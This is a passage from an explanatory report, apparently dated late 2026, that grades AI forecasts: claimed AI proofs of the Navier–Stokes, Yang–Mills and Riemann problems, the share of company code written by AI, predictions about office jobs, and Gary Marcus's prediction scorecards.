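| 722 manuscripts on open problems | 6 October, OpenAI | Experts found errors, and OpenAI withdrew three papers | Many of the rest |
| Yang–Mills theory is mathematically sound (first half of the problem) | 26 October, OpenAI | Five physicists whom OpenAI convened accepted it | The written proof, which OpenAI hasn't released |
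| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic with Claude | Specialists certified both the statement and the proof | Why the proof works |
| Navier–Stokes equations can break down with no outside force | 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster | No outside check reported by late November | The whole claim, which depends on a numerical certificate that the authors hadn't released |

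Four of these five claims concern Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. All five rely at least partly on Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step of an argument. Lean confirms that the code proves the statement written in it, but a person still has to check that this statement matches the original problem.

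The **Navier–Stokes** equations describe how fluids move, and the prize problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down, with the fluid's speed growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's model found a flow that does this while a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Raj, in *What is Navier-Stokes, the 90-year-old maths problem OpenAI says it solved?*, explains that this matches two of the statements in Clay's formulation. In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster claimed the stronger version, which has no outside force.

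OpenAI said it put about 10,000 agents on the Navier-Stokes problem for 88 hours and that another model then took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. If every agent ran throughout, the 88 hours would equal about a hundred years of continuous work by one agent.

The mathematicians in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believe that the proof is technically correct but have struggled to learn anything from its 166 pages. There is a dispute over how much of the proof the model discovered itself. Alpöge and Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. Infobae's *Instituto Clay valorará si la solución al problema de Navier-Stokes* (2026)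 reports that, under the prize rules, Clay considers whether a solution depends crucially on earlier work. Clay can't award the prize until at least two years after publication in a suitable journal, so it can't give a formal verdict before late 2028.

OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to its unreleased model and published the results it judged significant as 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each group answers one problem, the model produced results that OpenAI judged significant on about 9% of the problems. OpenAI didn't release the prompts, so outsiders can't tell how much help the model had.

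About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some of the others contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the first withdrawals came less than 24 hours after the release. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that a sign error had invalidated one paper and affected two related ones, and that OpenAI revised 14 others. Only 17 of the 722 papers were withdrawn or revised, mostly because people had time to read so few of them.

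Physicists use **Yang–Mills theory** to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The prize problem asks for a proof that the theory is mathematically sound and that it has a "mass gap", meaning that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claims to have proved only the first part. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the physicists checked whether the Lean code matched the problem, but "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. The code is public, so others can repeat the check. The proof builds on methods Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem, thinks that a proof of the mass gap has no such starting point and is probably "pretty far off".

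**Riemann.** The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns a function whose zeros govern how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. It states that all the zeros except some well-understood ones lie on a single line, where the real part is exactly one half. This proof has had by far the best outside check. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four steps:

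1. The statement came from Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, where experts had already vetted it.
2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's 17 million lines of code and got the same exported proof.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in his code is exactly the one in Mathlib.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with their own formal proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

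The result could be wrong only if all the checkers had missed the same mistake. On 4 December, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) called the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance" and said the work of understanding the proof was still to come.

The proof also settles a weaker claim from one of OpenAI's 722 October manuscripts, that the function has no zeros with a real part above 7/8. The claim must be true if the Riemann hypothesis is true, although OpenAI's argument for it could still contain a mistake.

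The Riemann proof was partly human work. Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps, some of which he admits he does not yet fully understand. People may also have been close to a proof without AI. Understanding AI reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof unaided, which mathematicians are still checking.

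### Were the predictions about discovery right?

OpenAI's prediction of "very small discoveries" was the most cautious of these, and AI clearly exceeded it. OpenAI expected "more significant discoveries" only in 2028 and beyond, but in mathematics they came about two years early, even if only the Riemann proof, which had a human partner and outside certification, counts as a large result. So AI companies don't always overestimate how fast AI will improve. They may do so less in planning documents than in interviews, though one example can't establish that.

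Altman's prediction of "novel insights" also came true. He predicted that systems would figure out new things, and a system that supplies missing steps in a proof of the Riemann hypothesis has done so. The best objection is that an insight is something people can understand and use, and nobody has got much understanding or use from these proofs yet. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, wrote that a proof and the understanding of it are "now clearly two quite different things". If an insight had to teach mathematicians a new method, the prediction would probably not have come true yet.

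Schmidt's 2025 forecast was roughly right, and off by months at most. If he made it early in the year, his twelve months ended before the major results of the autumn, but a December forecast would have covered all of them. He also predicted world-class AI programmers within one or two years, a period that extends into 2027.

The word "mathematician" is a bigger problem for the prediction than the date, because world-class mathematicians also choose problems, explain their ideas and write papers that others can use. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University described some of OpenAI's manuscripts as "AI garbage", according to Infobae, and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them. Some mathematicians suspect that OpenAI's model chose some of its own problems, because the questions are so specific. If so, that would be a step towards Hassabis's benchmark, but OpenAI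 didn't answer Scientific American's question about it.

Other forecasts about mathematics were either too optimistic or too pessimistic. Aidan McLau, who posts about AI on X, gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI o-series model would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. He was wrong, but by only about eight months if OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof holds and the model's name doesn't matter. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. According to Understanding AI, experienced forecasters gave a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026.

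In 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Mechanize, bet that within five years AI would produce number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, at $100,000 or less per paper. To win, he needs AI to write publishable papers within that price, not just prove hard theorems. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that Alpöge and Buckmaster alleged OpenAI spent about $15 million on computing for Navier–Stokes, 150 times the limit. But OpenAI says its average October result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, so cost may not be the main obstacle.

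These results make the nearer AGI dates somewhat more plausible, but it is hard to say by how much. Eliezer Yudkowsky said people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. But Understanding AI raises the possibility that the skills needed for such proofs don't extend far beyond mathematics and coding. A model can try thousands of flawed arguments and use the proof checker Lean to reject them, whereas medicine and materials science have no comparable checker. The best model scored 12% on GDPx, a benchmark of professional work, which also suggests that the skill has not yet spread very far. Hassabis's hope of curing all disease within about a decade depends much more on laboratory experiments and clinical trials than any result in pure mathematics does.

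### Do uneven abilities excuse "smarter than any human"?

jessicata called one of Musk's 2024 statements "mostly false" instead of simply false, because AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. At the end of 2025, the best model scored 37.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of specialist questions from many fields. Probably no single person would do as well, since nobody has studied all those fields. In August 2026, AI was nevertheless still far from being able to organise a wedding. Is such a system smarter than any one human?

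Musk didn't say how much weight each ability should get in deciding whether AI is "smarter", and the verdict on his April 2024 prediction depends on that. If "smarter" means knowing more facts about more subjects, AI had probably passed every individual before he spoke. If it means being better at every mental task, his prediction was plainly false.

According to NDTV, Musk in 2024 defined AGI as "smarter than the smartest human" and expected it "probably next year, within two years". Such a system should at least be able to lead work that very clever people do. But by Anthropic's count, Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026, two months after Musk's deadline. His forecast was therefore false on any meaningful reading.

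This defence does not work for Musk's prediction for the end of 2026, because he defined superintelligence as "smarter than any human at anything". Uneven abilities make that prediction easier to refute, since it fails if a person is still better at even one task. Choosing an approach to the Riemann hypothesis, as Alpöge did, may be one such task, and writing a mathematics paper that other mathematicians can follow certainly is.

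The favourable verdicts depend on how narrowly the speaker described the ability. A prediction of "novel insights" or "very small discoveries" requires AI to do only one thing, so its weaknesses elsewhere don't matter. The prediction of "world-class mathematicians" covers a whole profession, and AI now does one part of that job extraordinarily well and other parts badly.

The forecasts of AGI for 2028 to 2030 will face the same problem unless the forecasters say more about what would count as AGI. Hassabis has given the most specific criterion, the ability to invent important new hypotheses. But a system could meet that standard in 2030 without anyone knowing it yet, because it can take years to establish that a hypothesis is important.

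## Did AI take over programming and office work when predicted?

AI now writes most of the code at several leading software companies. This happened later than in the best-known prediction, and the companies still need programmers. Dario Amodei predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. By September 2025, it was writing about half of the code at Google and at his company, Anthropic.

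### What Amodei said

Amodei made two predictions when asked about jobs at an event in Washington on 10 March 2025. On AI writing 90% of the code, he said "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added, more tentatively, that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it (transcript, Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025).

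He added that programmers would still have to specify what the software should do, make the main design decisions and judge whether a design was secure. He thought this would make them more productive until AI learned to do those tasks too.

The first claim is a forecast with a deadline of 10 September 2025 at the latest. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* interprets it as giving about a 65% chance within six months. The second claim, like Altman's about robots, uses only the word "may", so no outcome could prove it wrong. Some news coverage presented the second claim as a forecast too. A photo caption in Fortune (2025) said that AI would be writing all code by the same time the next year.

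Amodei didn't say whose code he meant or how to count it, so the verdict depends on the reading.

| Reading | AI's share around September 2025 | Verdict at the deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All code, everywhere | About 40% | False |
| Code that reaches production, everywhere | 20% to 25% | False |
| New code at Google | 50% | False |
| Code merged at Anthropic | About 50% | False |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts that run once | Closer to 90% than to 50% | Possibly true |
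| Economically useful code | Unknown | Not checkable, but probably false |

The industry-wide figures are the weakest. Soon after the deadline, The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, to grade the prediction. Claude gave it an F and estimated the first two shares from industry surveys. Similarly, 1,149 respondents to a survey by Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, estimated that AI had generated or "significantly assisted" an average of 42% of the code they contributed in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). That includes code people wrote with help, so the share AI wrote by itself was presumably lower. These estimates are rough, but the true shares would have to be twice as high for the prediction to be correct.

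Large companies were no closer to the predicted level. AI wrote 25% of Google's new code in October 2024 and 50% by autumn 2025, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. Microsoft's share was about 30% in April 2025, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*.

In October 2025, the Redwood author estimated that AI wrote about 50% of merged code across Anthropic, and around 90% on a minority of teams. Merged code is code added to a codebase that colleagues use or customers receive. The author based the estimate on public remarks and private conversations with employees. Including scripts that somebody runs once and throws away raises the share a lot, but few people have those in mind when they ask how much code an engineer writes.

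jessicata graded the prediction "False in the relevant sense" and rejected a plain count of lines, because anyone can write a short program that produces endless lines of code. One reader replied that Amodei had been talking about jobs, so he probably meant something like economically useful code. Nobody measures that. AI's share of it was probably smaller than its share of lines, since AI makes it cheap to produce code that is worth very little. The same reader doubted that reading the claim as being about Anthropic is generous to Amodei. Companies that build routine applications from familiar patterns might have been able to leave more of their code to AI.

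### How Amodei graded himself

In September 2025 Amodei said that Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic, a range only the top of which matched the 90% he had predicted. In October he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the code at Anthropic, and Amodei answered that it was true on many teams but "not uniformly". Many journalists reported only the first answer. The Redwood author blamed Amodei more than the journalists for this, and was more troubled by his failure to admit that the prediction was wrong than by the error itself.

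In Patel's early 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei said that what he predicted had happened "at least at some places". He also said he had made the prediction eight or nine months earlier, but it had been about eleven. This mistake gives the prediction two or three extra months to come true.

If the Redwood author's 65% is a fair reading of Amodei's confidence, Amodei's failed prediction has a Brier score of 0.42, worse than the 0.25 he would have got for saying 50%. The Redwood author had expected the prediction to fail and claims "a little over 1 bit" of credit from Amodei, which would mean having given the actual outcome slightly more than twice the probability that Amodei did.

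### How late was it?

Three companies have figures from spring 2026, and they count different things.

| Company | AI's share | Date | What the company counted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | 75% of new code | April 2026 | Code that AI generated and engineers approved |
| A mid-sized software company, anonymous | About 90% of pull requests | April 2026 | Proposed changes that the company labelled as created by AI |
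| Anthropic | Over 80% of merged lines | May 2026 | Lines that its tracking system could attribute to Claude |

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* attributes 80% of merged lines of code to Claude. According to a footnote, the tracking system misses some of Claude's work, and the remaining lines include files that ordinary software generated automatically. If such files made up just over a tenth of all merged lines, Claude's share of the lines written by either Claude or a person would be 90%. Anthropic's leaders had publicly given a figure of 90% or more, but they were including scripts and experimental code.

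AI's share of merged code at Anthropic probably reached 90% around the spring of 2026, or perhaps a little later. The Redwood author had guessed that this would take 9 to 15 months from the original prediction, or until December 2025 to June 2026, which now looks about right. The anonymous company reached 90% in its thirteenth month. Both companies took about twice the six months Amodei allowed, or a little longer.

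Google will have taken longer still to reach 90%. Pichai (2026) gave the 75% figure in *Cloud Next ‘26* without explaining how Google counted. The ratio of AI-written to human-written code at Google tripled from 1:3 to 1:1 in the year to autumn 2025, then tripled again to 3:1 in about six months. Another tripling at the same speed would bring it to 9:1, or 90%, around October 2026, a year after Amodei's deadline, but outsiders can't confirm this because Google has stopped updating the number. According to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*, Pichai now calls the number "meaningless" because AI influences every piece of code the company touches.

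Nobody has a reliable figure for the whole industry, so it isn't clear whether the prediction, on its broadest reading, has come true yet.

The deadline for Amodei's looser remark about "essentially all" code was March 2026. Some individuals had reached that level by then. Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, said in January that he hadn't written any code himself for more than two months. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that AI wrote 70% to 90% of the code across the company. The blog Daring Fireball had noted the deadline a year earlier, expecting Amodei's prediction to look laughable. Its *Claim Chowder* (2026) concluded that he hadn't been exactly right, but that his remarks should be taken seriously.

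Two less famous predictions from 2025 did better. Mark Zuckerberg guessed that within 12 to 18 months AI would write most of the code for Meta's own AI efforts. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) reports that Meta was aiming for a level similar to Google's by the middle of that year. If Meta came close to that target, he was right. Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher, predicted that models would be able to work autonomously for full eight-hour days by mid-2026. METR's 16-hour estimate for Claude Mythos Preview supports him if a 50% success rate on tidy software tasks is enough. But OpenAI's data on its own research work suggest that its agents still failed at full-day tasks more often than they succeeded.

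### Does writing 90% of the code replace 90% of the programmers?

In the interview with Patel, Amodei called AI writing 90% of lines of code "a very weak criterion" and described a series of harder ones. The next is AI writing 100% of lines, followed by AI doing 90% of a software engineer's whole job, including testing and writing memos, and then all of it. Only after that does he expect demand for engineers to fall by 90%. For now, he says in Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* (2026), a company where Claude writes 90% of the code usually needs "just as many software engineers".

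AI writes nearly all the code at the anonymous company in the table. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked the output of 802 of its developers through their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it is merged. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of pull requests merged per engineer within a year. The company did not limit how much its developers could use AI tools.

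He and colleagues compared each developer's monthly output before and after the developer started using AI. They then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed, which removes the effect of company-wide changes. The size of AI's effect remains uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them.

Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times. In the main estimate, AI accounts for a 1.46-fold increase. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the gain built up as they used it more. Two stricter methods put the average gain at only 14% to 18%, with too much uncertainty to rule out zero. The researchers think these methods underestimate AI's effect because they attribute some of the growth it caused to general changes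 over time.

The developers' output of pull requests doubled, and AI wrote about nine of every ten, so the number they wrote themselves must have fallen from about 21 a month to about four. If they had kept writing as many as before, output would have risen tenfold. AI did take over most of the writing, but the developers stayed and did other things.

Reviewing was one of those things. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by letting AI review the code as well. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share where a person wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Developers didn't undo merged changes more often than before, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but this measure wouldn't reveal code that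 is slowly becoming harder to maintain.

The changes also got larger, so developers weren't just splitting the same work into smaller pieces to hit the target. But the gain was mostly in newer code. In projects started before 2022, adopting AI raised output by only about 12%, which could be chance. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. He and colleagues consider the company a nearly ideal place for AI tools, so most other companies should expect smaller gains.

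The Redwood post included a guess that engineers at a company where AI writes 90% of the code would be less than twice as productive. A commenter replied that anything below four times would be surprising. If pull requests are a fair proxy for productivity, the figure at this company was between 1.5 and 2.1 times, which is closer to the post's guess.

Anthropic may have gained more. Its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the true gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much, which Anthropic also thinks is somewhat too high. METR (2026) used a standard economic model to estimate the gain from the growth in code. The estimate is 2.75 to 2.91 times if all code is equally valuable, and 2.33 to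 2.66 times if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. It would be lower still if Claude writes more lines than a person would to do the same job.

### From code to finished software

More pull requests don't necessarily mean more software that people can use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured several stages of production for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. Using the earlier year avoids mistaking the many developers who use AI privately for non-users. As a check, they ran the same analysis on coding tools that don't use AI.

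Adopting all three generations of AI coding tools (autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone) led developers to produce an estimated 17 times as many lines of code. By the same estimates, commits, the bundles of changes that developers save together, rose by 180%. The number of projects they worked on rose by 50%, and the number of releases, or finished versions, by only 30%.

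Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking effect by the human work at each stage. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version of their model with a single stage shows how strong this is. Let A be the amount of code from AI, H the human effort spent on checking and finishing it, and Y the output:

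Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 follows from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. The equal weights are only for illustration. If A and H both start at 1, Y is also 1. Doubling the code raises output to 1.21. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it only to 1.26, because people can't check the code any faster. AI can raise that limit only by taking over some of the checking.

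Users have noticed even less change. Demirer and colleagues looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. From mid-2025, more new apps appeared on most of them, but total use of new apps didn't rise, and a growing share had almost no users. The apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which many professional programmers work on. It does show that the number of lines written is a poor measure of how useful code is, but not that AI-written code is useless.

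Google has moved to measures closer to output. Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'* reports Pichai's claim that in the four weeks after Google launched its Argon model, engineers submitted 30% more changes and had to reverse a third fewer. This is a before-and-after comparison over a short period, so it can't separate Argon's effect from anything else that changed.

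### Predictions about office jobs

Predictions about jobs have the same ambiguity. Some are about what AI will be able to do, and others about what employers will do with it.

| Speaker | Said | Prediction in brief | Deadline | Verdict, early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 2016 | AI will outperform radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten, so hospitals should stop training them | 2021, or late 2026 | False for the job as a whole |
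| @kimmonismus, an AI commentator on X | 2025 | With six more months of improvement, the agent Manus will replace half of all white-collar jobs | About six months later | False |
| Emad Mostaque (formerly Stability AI) | 2025 | AI will "probably" do any job at a screen "better, faster, and cheaper by next year" | End of 2026 | Open, but almost certain to fail |
| Dario Amodei | May 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% in one to five years | May 2030 | Open |
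| Mustafa Suleyman | February 2026 | AI will fully automate most office tasks within 12 to 18 months | August 2027 | Open |

The classic case is Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, or possibly ten. Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists. The ten years ended this autumn. AI did become good at finding particular diseases in scans, but radiologists also examine patients, advise other doctors and take responsibility for the diagnosis. Following his advice would have made a shortage of radiologists worse. The New York Times reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the paper that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only reading images, and had been wrong about the timing but not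 the direction.

Mostaque's prediction is about what AI can do, so it doesn't matter whether employers have bought the technology. A single counterexample is enough to disprove his claim about "any job", as it is for Musk's about "anything", and the low scores on the GDPx benchmark of professional work suggest that there are many. Nothing suggests that this will change by 31 December.

Amodei's warning to the news site Axios is harder to judge, because he said "could" and no official statistic counts entry-level office jobs. But unemployment is measurable. The US rate was 4.2% when he spoke and 4.3% in January 2026, so it would have to more than double to reach the bottom of his range. Guive Assadi, another commentator on jessicata's list, made a forecast compatible with Amodei's warning, giving less than a 30% chance that unemployment would stay above 10% for any six months in the next five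 years.

The best evidence for Amodei's prediction comes from young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied the payroll records of millions of American employees. They found that since late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs. Older workers in the same occupations had no such decline. The economists' August 2026 update put the gap at 19%, though its title begins *No Widespread Displacement*.

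Critics question whether AI caused the gap. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic stopped recruiting, which would hit young programmers first. The Stanford economists reply that the pattern remains when they compare workers within the same firm or leave out technology companies. This weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out, because a firm cutting costs for other reasons may also start with its youngest office staff.

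Other studies found no effect on the labour market as a whole. The Budget Lab at Yale reported in October 2025 that the mix of American occupations was changing only slightly faster than during earlier waves of technology. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no significant effect of chatbots on pay or hours in eleven exposed occupations. Both results are compatible with the Stanford one, since a drop in entry-level hiring in a few professions would barely change the totals. Both predate the agents of 2026. The 19% gap is a relative one among the youngest workers in the most exposed jobs, and even if AI caused all of it, it is well short of half.

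Suleyman's deadline, from an interview with the Financial Times, is eight months away. Whether his prediction comes true depends on adoption as well as ability, because a task isn't automated until someone uses AI to do it. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026, from a regular Census Bureau survey, that the share of US firms using AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. Large firms use it more than small ones, so the share of employees who work at firms using AI is higher. But the survey counts any use of AI, a far lower standard than the full automation Suleyman predicted for most of the work of lawyers, accountants and project managers. At software companies, where adoption was fastest, AI writes most of the code, but people still decide what to build and are responsible for the result.

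## How have the sceptics' predictions fared?

Sceptics have been good at predicting how slowly companies would deploy robots and driverless cars, and how unreliable language models would remain. They have been worse at predicting research breakthroughs and how investors would behave. The scores they report look better than this mixed record, partly because many of their predictions were safe and partly because, like Kurzweil, they usually judge these themselves.

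### Marcus's seven predictions for 2024

On 10 March 2024, Gary Marcus posted seven short predictions for the year on Twitter. As the year ended, he judged all seven "pretty much right on the money" in *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, with a possible caveat for o3, a model OpenAI had announced in December but not released. He later claimed a score of 7 out of 7 and asked for a critique from Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and gave him 3.25.

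Habryka wrote an opposite for each prediction and asked which version looked more correct in hindsight. This inversion test suits vague predictions, which can sound true until a reader sees the alternative. In the table, a "moat" is an advantage that rivals can't easily copy, and "hallucinations" are made-up claims that appear as fact in a model's output.

| Marcus's prediction | Habryka's opposite | Score |
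| --- | --- | --- |
| 7–10 models at the level of GPT-4 | Fewer than 7, or more than 10 | 0.35 |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | A massive advance | 0 |
| Price wars | Companies rarely have to cut prices to stay competitive | 1 |
| Very little moat for anyone | Leading companies can make a lot of money without worrying much about rivals | 0.8 |
| No robust solution to hallucinations | None written, as he saw nothing to argue about | 1 |
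| Modest lasting corporate adoption | Adoption close to zero, or among the fastest of any technology in US history | 0 |
| Modest profits, split 7–10 ways | Very low or very high returns, with most of the profit going to very few or very many companies | 0.1 |

Habryka counted more than 20 models, from over ten companies, trained with about as much computing power as GPT-4. He considered the biggest advance in years to be reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On profits, he pointed to the chipmaker Nvidia, which was earning more than it cost to run Anthropic and OpenAI combined.

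Marcus called the critique uncharitable and accused Habryka of motivated reasoning. He said that only about two models matched GPT-4 when he made the predictions, so seven to ten was a bold guess in the right direction. He argued that trying out a technology is not adopting it, and that Habryka had invented his own definition of profits. He was most annoyed about GPT-5. He said he got no credit for taking the risk of predicting that it wasn't imminent when practically everybody thought it was.

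Marcus has a point about GPT-5. A commenter found that in January 2024 a prediction market gave it a 76% chance of arriving before 2025, so Marcus went against the crowd and was right. But his main claim was "no massive advance", and he mentioned GPT-5 only in brackets. Another commenter observed that if the model's name decided the matter, OpenAI could have made the prediction false by calling one of its reasoning models GPT-5.

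One commenter agreed with Marcus on almost every item and said 2024 had made him steadily more pessimistic about language models. Another thought reasoning models were barely better than older ones, and that OpenAI had released them to distract investors from the missing GPT-5. That view has held up poorly, since reasoning models soon became the standard and their successors were solving famous mathematical problems by 2026.

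The two men disagree about the number of models because they associated with different people. By mid-2023, people who tracked chip production already commonly expected dozens of models at GPT-4's level, so a range of 7–10 looked low to them. Marcus would have won the point if he had written "at least seven" instead of giving a range.

The inversion test also has a weakness, because a middling claim has an extreme on either side and the judge decides how extreme to make them. Habryka's opposite of "modest" adoption leaves out adoption that is large but not record-breaking. One year was also too short to judge whether adoption would be "lasting". It did last, and the share of US firms using AI had reached 22% by August 2026, which some people would call modest and others remarkable.

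Habryka accepted that 4 out of 7 would not be a crazy score, though he thought 5 would be a stretch. The total would be about 4 if Marcus got half credit for the GPT-5 prediction and half for the one about profits, on the reasonable view that he didn't mean chipmakers. A commenter suggested a more precise version of the claim about advances: no system released in 2024 would improve on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3 by training a larger model. That version would have been fairly clearly true, but the commenter doubted that many people he knew would have disagreed with it.

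### Sixteen out of seventeen for 2025

Marcus made 25 predictions for 2025: 17 with high confidence, six with medium and two with low. A year later, he counted 16 of the 17 high-confidence predictions as correct. That count excludes the other eight, including one that 2025 "could well be" the year major AI companies' valuations started to fall. OpenAI was worth over $150 billion when he wrote that and $852 billion by March 2026.

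Sixteen of Marcus's 17 predictions came true, or 94%. If an ordinary newspaper reader would have given each prediction a 95% chance, that reader would have expected about 16 to come true, and Marcus's score shows no skill beyond the reader's. Many of the predictions do look that safe, including that copyright lawsuits would continue, that power consumption would rise and that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce. In November 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Gary Marcus's AI Forecasts* page gave the workforce prediction a 99.9% chance and the arrival of AGI that year only 4%. With two months left, though, both were easier to predict than they had been in January.

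Marcus, a prominent opponent of some of the predictions, was right to reject Elon Musk's forecast for the end of 2025. He also predicted that companies would hype AI agents endlessly while the agents remained unreliable outside narrow uses. He was right about that too, and for longer than he claimed, since OpenAI's agents were still failing at most research tasks of two to four hours in the autumn of 2026.

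Marcus has admitted some errors. In his review of 2024, he wrote that he had been "flat out wrong about investors", because he had doubted that OpenAI would raise another big round of funding. He also conceded that AI-generated misinformation had done less harm than he had feared, and that he had overstated his case by calling 2024 the year of AI disillusionment.

### His list for 2026

Marcus made fewer predictions for 2026, and most of them are harder to judge.

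| Prediction | Verdict, early December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| No AGI in 2026 or 2027 | Open, but holding on his definition |
| Humanoid home robots will be "all demo and very little product" | Open, but likely to be true |
| Work on new approaches, such as world models and neurosymbolic AI, will escalate | Probably true, but he set no threshold |
| 2025 will be known as the peak of the bubble, when Wall Street began to lose confidence | Not checkable, with the evidence so far against it |
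| The backlash against generative AI will escalate | True |
| AI will be an issue in the midterm elections for the first time | Not checkable as worded |
| Trump "may eventually" distance himself from AI | Not checkable |
| These predictions will do less well than the previous year's | Open |

Marcus doubted that many people would still publicly disagree with him about AGI, but several prominent ones did. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put himself "70 to 80%" of the way there, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said AGI had already arrived. Huang used a low standard, which an agent could meet by building one briefly popular billion-dollar app. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building another Nvidia at zero.

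An essay in *Nature* claimed that AGI had arrived. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that this claim depends on replacing AGI's original meaning, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, with good performance on tests. They are right that test scores can mislead. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* also treats the gap between tidy tasks and messy real ones as one of the biggest open questions in forecasting AGI. But there is no agreed threshold for "flexible competence", so a sceptic who relies on it can keep denying that AGI has arrived for a long time.

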